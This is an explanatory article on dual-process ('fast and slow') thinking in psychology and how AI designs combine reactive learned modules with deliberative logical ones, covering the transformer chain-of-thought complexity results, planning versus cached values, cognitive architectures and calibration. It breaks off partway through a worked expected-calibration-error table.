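# Fast and slow thinking in AI: combining learned reactive modules with deliberative logical modules

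## The two kinds of thinking and what AI took from them

Dual-process theory is the view in psychology that human thought takes two broad forms: a fast, automatic and almost effortless one, usually called System 1, and a slow, deliberate and tiring one, usually called System 2. Most adults can multiply 3 by 4 with System 1 but need System 2 for 34 times 27. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used the distinction as a plan for building machines. Dozens of studies at the frontier of the field use it as their guide, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025). One common design joins a reactive module, a learned component that goes from input to answer in a small, fixed number of steps, to a deliberative module, which works through as many intermediate steps as the problem needs. Whether this design copies anything real about human thought depends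 on what the distinction amounts to, which psychologists have debated for decades.

The best-known illustration is a puzzle from a short test that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? "Ten cents" comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. On the traditional account, System 1 supplies the ten cents, and people reach five cents only if they stop and check. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) sets out this account in order to dispute it.

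### From a card puzzle to Kahneman

The theory goes back to an older puzzle. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 can break the rule, and the 7 might have an A behind it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that only about 10% of people choose this pair. People typically choose A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions. In the 1970s, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found that people who made this matching choice then justified it by the logic of the task. Apparently, they had picked the cards by some process other than logic and used reasoning afterwards to defend the choice.

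Psychologists in several areas proposed similar theories, often without knowing of one another's work. Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that associative and rule-based reasoning run in parallel from the start, each producing its own answer. In 1999 Keith Stanovich collected about a dozen such theories and gave their two halves the neutral names System 1 and System 2; by 2004 the list had reached 23. Stanovich and Richard West also showed that people who resist the tempting answer on many of these puzzles tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Daniel Kahneman, who had catalogued systematic errors of judgement with Amos Tversky since the early 1970s, then popularised the labels in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In Kahneman's "default-interventionist" account, unlike Sloman's, System 1 produces an answer first, and System 2 starts later, if at all, and may replace it.

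### Defining features and mere correlates

By this time the two columns of properties had grown long. Evans (2008) reviewed the theories and found that theorists described the properties in ways "remarkably consistent from theory to theory". But agreement among theorists does not show that the properties occur together in people. Five years later, Evans and Stanovich kept only a few as defining features and reclassified the rest as correlates, which often, but not always, accompany them.

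| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; supports reasoning about hypothetical cases |
| Typical correlates | Fast, parallel, associative, nonconscious, prone to bias, independent of cognitive ability | Slow, serial, rule-based, conscious, usually correct on laboratory tasks, correlated with cognitive ability |

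Working memory is the mental store that holds a few items while a person uses them, such as the partial products in 34 times 27. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, without controlled attention. Hypothetical reasoning needs what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from a belief. Someone who tests "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem supposes the ball costs that much, works out a total of $1.20 and rejects that price, without ever believing that the shop charges $1.20.

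Speed is not a defining feature of either kind of thinking, since people can deliberate quickly and casually as well as slowly and carefully. Error is not a defining feature either. System 1 is mostly right in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, one with useful cues that a person has practised using. It does badly in a hostile environment, where such cues are missing or where others have arranged them for their own gain, as supermarkets do with their floor space. Deliberation can also produce biases. Evans and Stanovich had by then replaced the labels System 1 and System 2 with "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism where there are many, including emotional reactions, learned associations and skills that practice has made automatic. The older labels have stuck, and they do little harm as names for kinds of processing, as long as they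 are not taken to mean two separate places in the brain.

Evans and Stanovich's evidence that the two kinds of thinking really differ comes largely from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In one set of experiments, 71% of participants accepted this invalid argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 56% accepted a valid argument whose conclusion was that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. These results show that both belief and logic influence the answer, but a theory with one kind of process could also explain that. Evans and Stanovich put more weight on experiments in which people are hurried or have to hold something unrelated in memory. Under those conditions, logical accuracy falls and belief bias rises. If the extra demands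 had simply made the task harder, one would expect people to guess, which would have reduced both accuracy and belief bias.

The paper did not end the debate over dual-process theories, although it became the second-most cited of the papers published in Sage journals in 2013, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

### Do the features come in two clusters?

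Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and that the features assigned to each system do not reliably occur together. Two years later, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two of them would occur if the features formed two fixed sets.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh went further in a 2018 article and a follow-up letter, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018). They argued that no one had shown that four of the most familiar features (whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable) correlate, that there were good reasons to think they do not, and that the features themselves are incoherent. A practised typist, for example, means to write a word but spends hardly any effort on it and is unaware of the individual finger movements, so a single act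 has features of both types. Melnikoff and Bargh concluded that psychologists should abandon the division into two types.

Evans, Stanovich, De Neys and two colleagues replied that the critics had attacked a list of features which current theorists no longer defend, and that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that cleanly divides the two kinds of thinking. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, so a theory consisting of it alone is hardly a theory. They added that the theorists who had rejected the list kept using it, and their letter quotes passages from those theorists' own papers that describe Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous and unconscious.

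The second answer is fair. The first would be decisive against anyone who denied all correlation, but Evans and Stanovich predict correlations under stated conditions and also predict where these should vanish. For example, they predict that intelligence should matter much less on the card puzzle when realistic content makes the right cards obvious, and the results bear this out. So a narrow distinction survives, but not the claim that all the features associated with each system occur together. A quick or wrong answer need not have come from System 1. An engineer who specifies a machine's System 2 as "the slow, accurate, rule-based part" has copied three correlates and left out the definition. That definition mentions human working memory, so applying it to a machine requires a substitute, and the obvious candidate is a store of intermediate results.

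### Sound intuitions, and what starts deliberation

Wim De Neys, a psychologist at the French research organisation CNRS, has challenged a different part of the traditional view, the assumption that only deliberation, and not System 1, can produce the correct answer to problems such as the bat and ball. He calls this assumption exclusivity.

The main evidence against exclusivity comes from experiments in which participants answer twice. They first give whatever comes to mind, against a deadline and often while memorising something unrelated, which leaves little chance to deliberate. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like. De Neys reports that people who finish with "five cents" have often said so from the start, whereas exclusivity predicts that they would mostly have started with "ten". Corrections do happen, but they are the exception. A large study by Lawson, Larrick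 and Soll (2020) also found that constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy only from about 62% to 52% across many classic bias tasks. De Neys attributes these correct intuitions to practice. Adults have met fractions and simple algebra many times at school, and a procedure that once took effort can become automatic.

Participants may still have deliberated briefly before the deadline. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because the theory has no fixed time at which intuition ends. But tightening the deadline and increasing the memory load typically don't change the results, which makes this objection seem weaker.

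Exclusivity also creates a logical problem in explaining what triggers deliberation. Kahneman proposed that System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when the intuitive answer conflicts with System 2's own considerations. But if only deliberation can produce those considerations, a person must already have deliberated to find out that they need to. Sloman's parallel arrangement avoids this circularity by running both processes all the time, but it loses the saving of effort that made having two processes attractive.

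De Neys's way out is to let System 1 produce both answers and to make the conflict between them the trigger. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, depending on how firmly practice has tied it to the problem. With I₁ and I₂ for the two strengths, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation begins when U passes a threshold d. Suppose that d is 0.6. A person for whom "ten cents" has strength 0.9 and "five cents" 0.2 has an uncertainty of 0.3, and answers "ten cents" without further thought. For somebody with more practice in algebra the strengths might be 0.8 and 0.7. Uncertainty is then 0.9, and deliberation starts. A problem that prompts no intuition at all gives U = 1, so new problems trigger deliberation automatically. The same quantity brings it to an end. Thinking strengthens or suppresses the competing intuitions, and once U drops below d the person stops. It can also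 raise U, for instance when a search for reasons in favour of the stronger intuition turns up none.

De Neys offers the formula as one possible representation. U measures disagreement among intuitions, not the chance of being wrong, so a strong but mistaken intuition with no rival produces low uncertainty and does not prompt deliberation. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who felt confident in a first answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Any machine that uses its own confidence to decide when to deliberate can fail in the same way.

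In August 2026, Beucler and De Neys restated the case with newer data in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*. Instructions to stop and think bring only weak gains, and large payments for correct answers help little and sometimes hurt, which suggests that bias doesn't come simply from too little thinking. In their own meta-analysis, extra time did not substantially increase the rate at which the most biased reasoners corrected their errors; it mostly helped people who were less biased to begin with. They also describe an experiment that asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Those who made this mistake were still less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly, even under a deadline and a memory load, so some trace of the right answer was evidently present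 before any deliberation. This suggests that designers of AI systems should not put all the intelligence into the deliberative part.

### What AI took over

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mainly at IBM, starts from Kahneman's version. It draws a "very loose parallel" between the two systems and the two main traditions of AI. System 1 resembles machine learning, in which a program learns from data, and System 2 resembles the older tradition of logic, search and planning, which works on explicit symbols.

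The usual tool in machine learning is the neural network, a long calculation built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A network for reading digits might take the brightness of the 784 points in a small photograph and produce ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Training sets the weights. If the photograph shows a 7 and the network gives the highest score to 1, the training program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After many thousands of photographs, the network usually gives the highest score to the right digit.

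A logic program, by contrast, consists of facts and if-then rules. For example, a rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. Given the facts that Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cara, a solver (the program that applies the rules) derives that Ann is Cara's grandparent. Search means trying possibilities in some order until one meets the goal. A chess program considers a move, the replies to it, the answers to those replies and so on. There are soon too many possibilities for a computer to examine, so many chess programs use a trained network to choose which sequences of moves to examine. Booch and colleagues see the same division of labour in people, whose quick hunches narrow down what slow reasoning has to examine.

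Booch and colleagues note that problems can also move from System 2 to System 1. Reading one's native language, for example, requires System 2 at first but passes to System 1 once enough solved examples have accumulated. They hesitate to copy other features of human thought, and ask whether a machine should share the human limit of deliberating about only one hard problem at a time or run several lines of reasoning in parallel. They suggest that a machine should turn to System 2 when System 1 finds no solution, when a mistake would have serious consequences or when somebody needs an explanation. These conditions are sensible, but they omit the case that troubles De Neys, in which System 1 returns a wrong answer.

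Language models fit the parallel less neatly. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. After the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". A program adds the chosen word to the text and runs the network again. Each run is a single pass from input to output, which looks like System 1. But a model that writes "2x + 1 = 1.10" before it names the price of the ball can use that line in later runs, as a person uses notes on paper. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought, and they let one network do work that the parallel divides between two modules.

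### Adding up photographs of digits

One small task that combines the two halves is adding handwritten digits shown in photographs. Given a photograph of a 3 and one of a 5, the machine should output 8. It has to recognise the digits, and nobody has managed to write good rules for doing that because people form a 3 in countless ways. It then has to add them, using rules that are short, exact and centuries old.

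In the version that researchers use to test combined systems, the training examples give only the total, not the individual digits. If two photographs add up to 8, nine ordered pairs of digits would fit, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. The ambiguity grows with the number of photographs. Two photographs can show 100 combinations of digits, while ten can show ten billion, with only 91 possible totals. A single network could try to learn to compute the total directly from brightness values, but it would have to learn addition from the examples too. A logic program can state addition in a few lines but cannot read a photograph.

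## Formal definitions of reactive and deliberative processing

In the machine that adds up photographs of digits, it seems natural to call the network that reads the digits reactive and the program that adds them deliberative. The network learned its skill from examples, takes the same number of steps for every photograph, and stores its knowledge across thousands of weights. A person wrote the program, which takes more steps for longer sums and has rules that anyone can read. Each of these three differences could define the distinction. They give the same classification for this machine but different ones for other machines, so a definition has to choose between them.

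At least four definitions have a formal version. They turn on how many steps a computation takes, on whether it plans ahead or uses stored values, on whether its knowledge is explicit, and on whether it finds a general rule before it answers. Four cases help to test them:

- a language model that writes out its steps
- a chess network that picks a move from the board in a single pass
- a chess program that searches through sequences of moves with hand-written rules
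- a table of condition-action rules written in logic, such as "if there is an obstacle ahead, turn right"

### Counting the steps

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process a whole text at once through a stack of layers. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small calculation then transforms the result. A longer text requires more computation in each layer but adds no layers, so a single pass has a fixed number of stages however long the problem is.

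The class TC0, from complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems need), fits this limit. It is defined using circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple yes-or-no function. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with "not", "and", "or" and "majority" gates, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. A majority gate checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a single pass stays inside TC0. A small circuit can replace each transformer operation, using majority gates for the averages. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuits still have constant depth when joined end to end.

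The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n. These steps run one after another, so each can depend on the result of the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains if it may write before it answers. Let f be the function that takes a text and returns the next token. Then k written steps amount to applying f again and again:

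f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The dot means that the new token joins the end of the text. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps, where t may depend on n, and let TIME(t) be the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right-hand side, the main result is

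TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

If t can be any power of n, both ends of this chain come to P, so the middle must be P as well.

In the proof of the left-hand side, each token records one step of the Turing machine, namely its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer doesn't keep a copy of the tape, so it uses attention to retrieve the symbol under the head. Attention adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. The written steps store intermediate results, providing the substitute for working memory required in a definition for machines.

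How much the transformer gains depends on how much it writes.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems that some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Few more, or none |
| About n | Everything that a Turing machine can solve in about n steps |
| Any power of n | Exactly the class P |

With about n written steps, a transformer can, for example, track a ball hidden under one of five cups through n swaps by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each swap is trivial, but the final position depends on all of them in order. Nobody knows a circuit of constant depth and reasonable size that solves this problem for any number of swaps, and the field's standard conjectures imply that none exists. By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any concrete problem on which log n written steps would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta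 list a later result showing that transformers with such short chains stay within TC0. A module limited to a fixed number of written steps is still reactive in this sense, because the number has to grow with the problem.

The result assumes that the transformer calculates with numbers whose length in bits grows only as the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to represent a position in the text. The proof that written steps suffice also idealises attention, by having it average evenly over the highest-scoring tokens and never include the current one, and slightly generalises how transformers rescale their internal numbers. These idealisations seem harmless, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if their chains of thought may be as long as they like. A more important limitation is that the theorem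 concerns which weights exist, not which weights training produces. Merrill and Sabharwal point this out, and add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

The gap between a single pass and a long chain of thought also depends on TC0 being smaller than P. If the two classes were equal, a wide enough single pass could in principle solve everything that a chain of polynomial length can. Nearly everyone in the field expects them to differ, but the question was still open in August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. The AI-generated mathematics of that autumn did not settle it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by early October, none of which separates TC0 from P. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about calculations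 that use only addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and P.

Writing out intermediate steps provably adds power to a weaker kind of transformer, one whose numbers have a fixed length in bits however long the text. In a single pass, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC0, a class like TC0 but without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute a majority. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, 2024) showed that the same kind of transformer can reproduce any circuit of T gates, including one that computes a majority, by writing about T steps.

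The steps also don't have to be in words. A looped transformer runs its layers repeatedly on its own internal numbers before it produces any text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looping can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. A definition should therefore count the steps that depend on earlier ones, whether or not a person can read them.

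By this definition, the searching chess program and the language model that writes out its steps are deliberative. The chess network is reactive. The table of rules is also reactive, because a machine can check all its conditions at once and act on the one that holds.

The classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, but a chessboard always has 64 squares. In principle, an astronomically large table could hold the best move for every position, so the theorem alone cannot show that chess needs search. The theorem does apply to chess on an n-by-n board, but Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on such a board takes exponential time. Neither a reactive module using a single pass nor a deliberative module using a chain of thought of polynomial length can therefore play it perfectly.

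A problem's complexity class also may not match how a person solves it. Multiplication is the textbook example of System 2 thinking, yet it lies in TC0 for numbers of any length. A wide enough circuit of constant depth can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, while a person with a pencil needs about a million small steps. The definition should therefore classify the computation a machine carries out, not the minimum the problem requires.

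### Stored values and planning

Researchers who study learning by trial and error distinguish reactive from deliberative processing differently. They study agents (animals, people or machines) that move between states by taking actions and sometimes receive rewards. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has two ways to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s.

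One way is to store, or cache, the estimate and correct it after each experience. The standard form of the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets measures how much better the outcome was than expected. To act, the agent looks up the stored values and takes the action with the highest one.

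The other way is to calculate the value at the moment of choice from a model of the world, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. The agent computes each Q on the right the same way, one move further ahead, so it explores a branching tree of possible futures.

The two methods agree after long experience of a stable world, but they differ when something changes. Daw, Niv and Dayan set out to explain a well-known type of experiment that shows this. Rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and test the rats while the lever delivers no food. Rats with moderate training press less, but rats with very long training often carry on. Suppose that pressing has a stored value of 1 and that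 α is 0.1. Making the food unappealing doesn't change the stored value. The first unrewarded press lowers it to 0.9, and it takes seven presses to bring it below 0.5. A rat that plans combines "pressing brings food" with "that food is now worthless" and computes a value of zero before its first press.

Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for an autonomous machine, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, contains a similar pair and compares it with System 1 and System 2. In Mode-1, one network turns what the machine perceives into a description s of the current state, and a second network, the policy A, returns an action directly:

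a = A(s)

In Mode-2, the machine considers a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost function C scores them:

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ), with the actions chosen to make Σ C(sₜ) as small as possible

The machine adjusts the imagined actions until the total cost stops falling, carries out the first one, then observes again and makes a new plan. LeCun also suggests training the policy to reproduce the actions found by planning, a form of distillation that would turn a Mode-2 skill into a Mode-1 skill. In both modes, the components that predict and act are learned neural networks, and neither mode uses logic.

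In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) sort methods of choosing actions by when the search for good actions takes place. For a spinal reflex, the search happened before the animal existed, at what an engineer would call design time. For a habit, it happens during training, which condenses experience into a policy. For an animal working out a detour around an obstacle, it happens on the spot. This is perhaps the clearest statement of the difference between reactive and deliberative processing, because it defines reactive processing as reusing the results of earlier search.

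The definition fits three of the test cases well. The chess network relies on work done in training and the table of rules on work done by its author, while the searching program does the work during the game. The definition fits the language model less well. The model is planning if it lists possible moves and predicts the replies. When it writes out a long multiplication, there are no actions to compare or future states to predict, yet it would be odd to deny that it is deliberating. A definition that mentions only planning is therefore too narrow, because planning is just one form of deliberation.

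Defining deliberation as planning has two advantages over counting steps. An observer can test for planning by changing the value of a goal and checking whether behaviour changes before any new experience. The definition also captures the hypothetical reasoning that Evans and Stanovich include in their definition of System 2, because a planner represents future states as suppositions, separate from its representation of the present.

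### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Several computer models of the mind make the form of knowledge the dividing line. CLARION, which the cognitive scientist Ron Sun and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, has two levels. At the bottom, a neural network learns the value of each action from experience, with an update like the one for cached values. Its knowledge is implicit, in that no single weight means anything by itself. At the top are explicit rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", in which each part has a meaning that a person could state. Both levels recommend actions, and CLARION can combine them by a weighted sum:

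V(a) = w₁ · V₁(a) + w₂ · V₂(a)

V₁ and V₂ are the values that the bottom and top levels assign to action a, and the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each value counts.

Knowledge can also move from the network to the rules. When the network chooses an action that turns out well, CLARION writes a rule that records the situation and the action. It widens the rule's conditions if the rule keeps succeeding and narrows them if the rule starts to fail. This lets CLARION model people who can do something before they can explain how.

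Another account assigns if-then rules to System 1 instead. In *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) start from the Common Model, a design that summarises what many computer models of the mind have in common. Its five components are perception, action, working memory, declarative memory for facts and procedural memory for skills. In the simplest version, procedural memory consists of productions, which are if-then rules that fire automatically when their conditions match the contents of working memory. Each firing takes about 50 milliseconds. System 1, at its simplest, is a series of these firings. System 2 appears when no production fits the task and the model has to retrieve facts from declarative memory for its productions to work on.

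To multiply 17 by 16, for example, the model might retrieve a method, work out 17 × 10 = 170, hold that in working memory, work out 17 × 6 = 102 and add the two to get 272. Each stage takes further cycles of retrieving and firing. Conway-Smith and West suggest that people may experience the number of cycles as effort, but they also consider other explanations, such as the amount of rewriting in working memory or the number of components in use.

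*Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) concludes that System 2 is built on System 1 rather than opposed to it, because even the most careful reasoning needs productions (if-then rules) to retrieve facts and act on them. Both systems need working memory, because productions fire in response to its contents. Few if any of the features usually used to distinguish the two systems belong to only one of them, and most form a spectrum.

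The point about working memory appears to contradict Evans and Stanovich, who define System 1 as processing that does not need working memory, partly because they use the term differently. They mean a limited store that takes controlled attention to use, while in the Common Model working memory is the component through which nearly all information passes. Productions need it because the model's designers connected the components that way, so the requirement is not a finding about people. The claim that System 2 is built on System 1 is more useful because it also holds for machines. A language model's chain of thought consists entirely of single passes, and a chess program's search consists of simple, automatic operations.

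Whether knowledge is explicit is therefore a poor test of how a machine processes it. CLARION counts an if-then rule as explicit knowledge, while the Common Model places it in procedural memory, which the mind cannot inspect directly. The same rule fires in a single step in both. Retrieving facts doesn't distinguish System 1 from System 2 either, since Conway-Smith and West accept that System 1 can involve it. Their distinction then rests mainly on the number of cycles, which is close to counting steps.

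### Predicting an answer or finding a rule

The remaining definition concerns problems that come with examples. Suppose that 2 goes with 5, 3 goes with 7 and 10 goes with 21. What goes with 50? A direct predictor takes the examples and the new input x together and returns an answer:

y = f(x₁, y₁, …, xₘ, yₘ, x)

A rule learner works in two stages. It first looks for a rule h that fits all the examples, and then applies it:

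find h such that h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, then y = h(x)

Here h could be "double it and add one", which gives 101. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik called the direct route transduction, in contrast to induction, which goes through a general rule. A rule that lists the three pairs and returns zero for any other input also fits the examples, so a rule learner needs to restrict the rules it considers or prefer simple ones.

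Anyone can check a rule, and it works as well for 50 million as for 50. A direct predictor may do badly on inputs far from its training examples, though its weights might just as well encode the same rule. An observer who sees only the answers can't always tell the predictor from the rule.

This definition of deliberation, though, treats finding h and applying h as one activity, when the two can differ in kind. Finding h usually means trying many candidates, which takes a variable number of steps, while applying it may take only one. Somebody who worked out "double it and add one" yesterday can use it today with no induction and almost no thought. The searching chess program fits the definition even less well. It deliberates at length over every move but induces nothing, because its programmers supplied the rules of chess.

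### Learned or logical is a separate question

The four definitions classify the test cases as follows.

| | Number of steps | Stored values or planning | Form of knowledge | Direct prediction or induced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writing out steps | Deliberative | Depends on the task | Mixed: implicit weights, explicit text | Depends on the task |
| Chess network, single pass | Reactive | Reactive | Reactive | Reactive |
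| Chess program with search | Deliberative | Deliberative | Deliberative | Unclear: uses rules but induces none |
| Table of condition-action rules | Reactive | Reactive | Deliberative | Unclear: uses rules but induces none |

The table of rules causes the sharpest disagreement. Its knowledge is as explicit as knowledge can be, and it does no thinking at all. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, gave a good explanation of how this can be, using emergencies on the London Underground. Imagine a passenger with these goals and beliefs:

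- If there is an emergency, get help.
- There is an emergency if there is a fire.
- A passenger on a train gets help by alerting the driver.
- A passenger alerts the driver by pressing the alarm button.

When the passenger sees a fire, they can reason forwards to the conclusion that there is an emergency and that help is needed, then backwards from getting help to alerting the driver and from there to pressing the button. Somebody could also do this reasoning in advance and keep only the rule that if there is a fire and you are on a train, you press the alarm button. Kowalski calls this compiling. The short rule is a sentence of logic and follows from the longer list, but applying it takes one step instead of several. However, it leaves out the reason for pressing the button, so it provides no alternative if the button is broken. A passenger who still knows that the aim is to alert the driver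 can look for another way. A cached value has the same weakness when food loses its appeal.

So whether a module is reactive or deliberative does not depend on whether it consists of a learned network or of logical rules, and all four combinations exist.

| | Learned network | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive** | Chess network that picks a move in a single pass | Table of condition-action rules |
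| **Deliberative** | Language model that writes out its steps | Chess program that searches with hand-written rules |

Booch and colleagues loosely matched machine learning to System 1 and logic to System 2, which covers only the top left and bottom right of this table. LeCun's Mode-2 belongs at the bottom left, with the language model. Many chess programs combine modules from opposite corners by placing a learned network inside a hand-written search. The columns describe the form of a module's knowledge, not how it was acquired, since a program can also learn logical rules from examples.

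Dupoux and colleagues distinguish System A, learning from observation, from System B, learning from action. They argue that this distinction is independent of the one between System 1 and System 2, because A and B are modes of learning, while 1 and 2 are modes of inference. A single pass is an example of System 1 inference, and tree search and chain of thought are examples of System 2. A machine that learns from a fixed collection of data can simply correct its weights, or it can run simulations first and learn from those. A machine that learns from action can act by reflex or from a plan. The paper covers all four combinations. Statistical learning pairs observation with System 1, and causal learning pairs it with System 2. Policy learning pairs action with System 1, and learning through planning pairs it with System 2.

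In chess, for example, one network can learn from records of other players' games and another by playing against itself, and both can then choose their moves in a single pass. An observer could not tell from their play which was which. Dupoux and colleagues make the argument tentatively, and it establishes only that every combination is possible, not that all are equally common or easy to build. It also applies only to modules that learn, so it does not cover a hand-written table of rules.

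### What counting steps leaves out

Counting steps is the most useful of the four definitions. It classifies every test case clearly, it applies equally to networks and to logic, and theorems show what extra steps can achieve. The other definitions also tend to reduce to it. Planning and searching for a rule both take many steps that build on one another, and the Common Model's account of effort is largely a count of cycles. Describing the two modules by their number of steps was therefore sound, but the description needs two changes. A reactive module need not be learned, and each step of a deliberative module must be able to use the stored results of earlier steps.

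This definition doesn't specify what the steps contain. A program that counted to a million and then looked up a cached answer would take many steps without deliberating, so the definition must also require the answer to depend on the intermediate results. It is similarly doubtful that a language model is deliberating if its written steps don't affect its conclusion. Even with the added requirement, the definition doesn't distinguish working through a long multiplication from imagining what would happen if the alarm button failed. That distinction requires the idea of planning with a model of the world.

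The definition also does not cover learning, which matters for the task that researchers use to test combined machines. Adding a list of numbers of any length is in TC0, because majority gates can do it at constant depth. The reason to give the sum of ten photographed digits to a separate logic program must therefore be that a network has trouble learning to add from examples that show only the totals, not that addition needs many successive steps.

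## Reactive modules and how much one pass can do

A photographed digit passes through a reactive module in a few stages, which are easy to follow. The first layer applies its weights W₁ to the 784 brightness values x, adds a constant b₁ for each unit and sets negative results to zero:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

If the layer has 100 units, h is a list of 100 numbers. This list is the network's learned representation of the photograph. Nobody decides beforehand what each number stands for. Training finds weights that make h useful for telling digits apart, so one unit might respond to a stroke along the top and another to a closed loop. A second layer turns h into the ten scores:

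z = W₂h + b₂

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The sum runs over all ten digits. Suppose the network gives a score of 4 to the digit 7, 2 to the digit 1, 1 to the digit 9 and 0 to each of the others. The probabilities are then about 0.76 for 7, 0.10 for 1, 0.04 for 9 and 0.01 for each remaining digit. The module can output just the most probable digit or all ten probabilities. A program that adds the digits can use the full list to allow for the chance that the 7 is really a 1.

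### Calibration

The figure of 0.76 helps the adding program only if answers given that probability are right about 76% of the time. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) defines a classifier as calibrated when a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p are positive. Weather forecasters were the first to face this test. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them.

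The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen answer, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. With two bins and 100 photographs, the calculation might look like this:

| Bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
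|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

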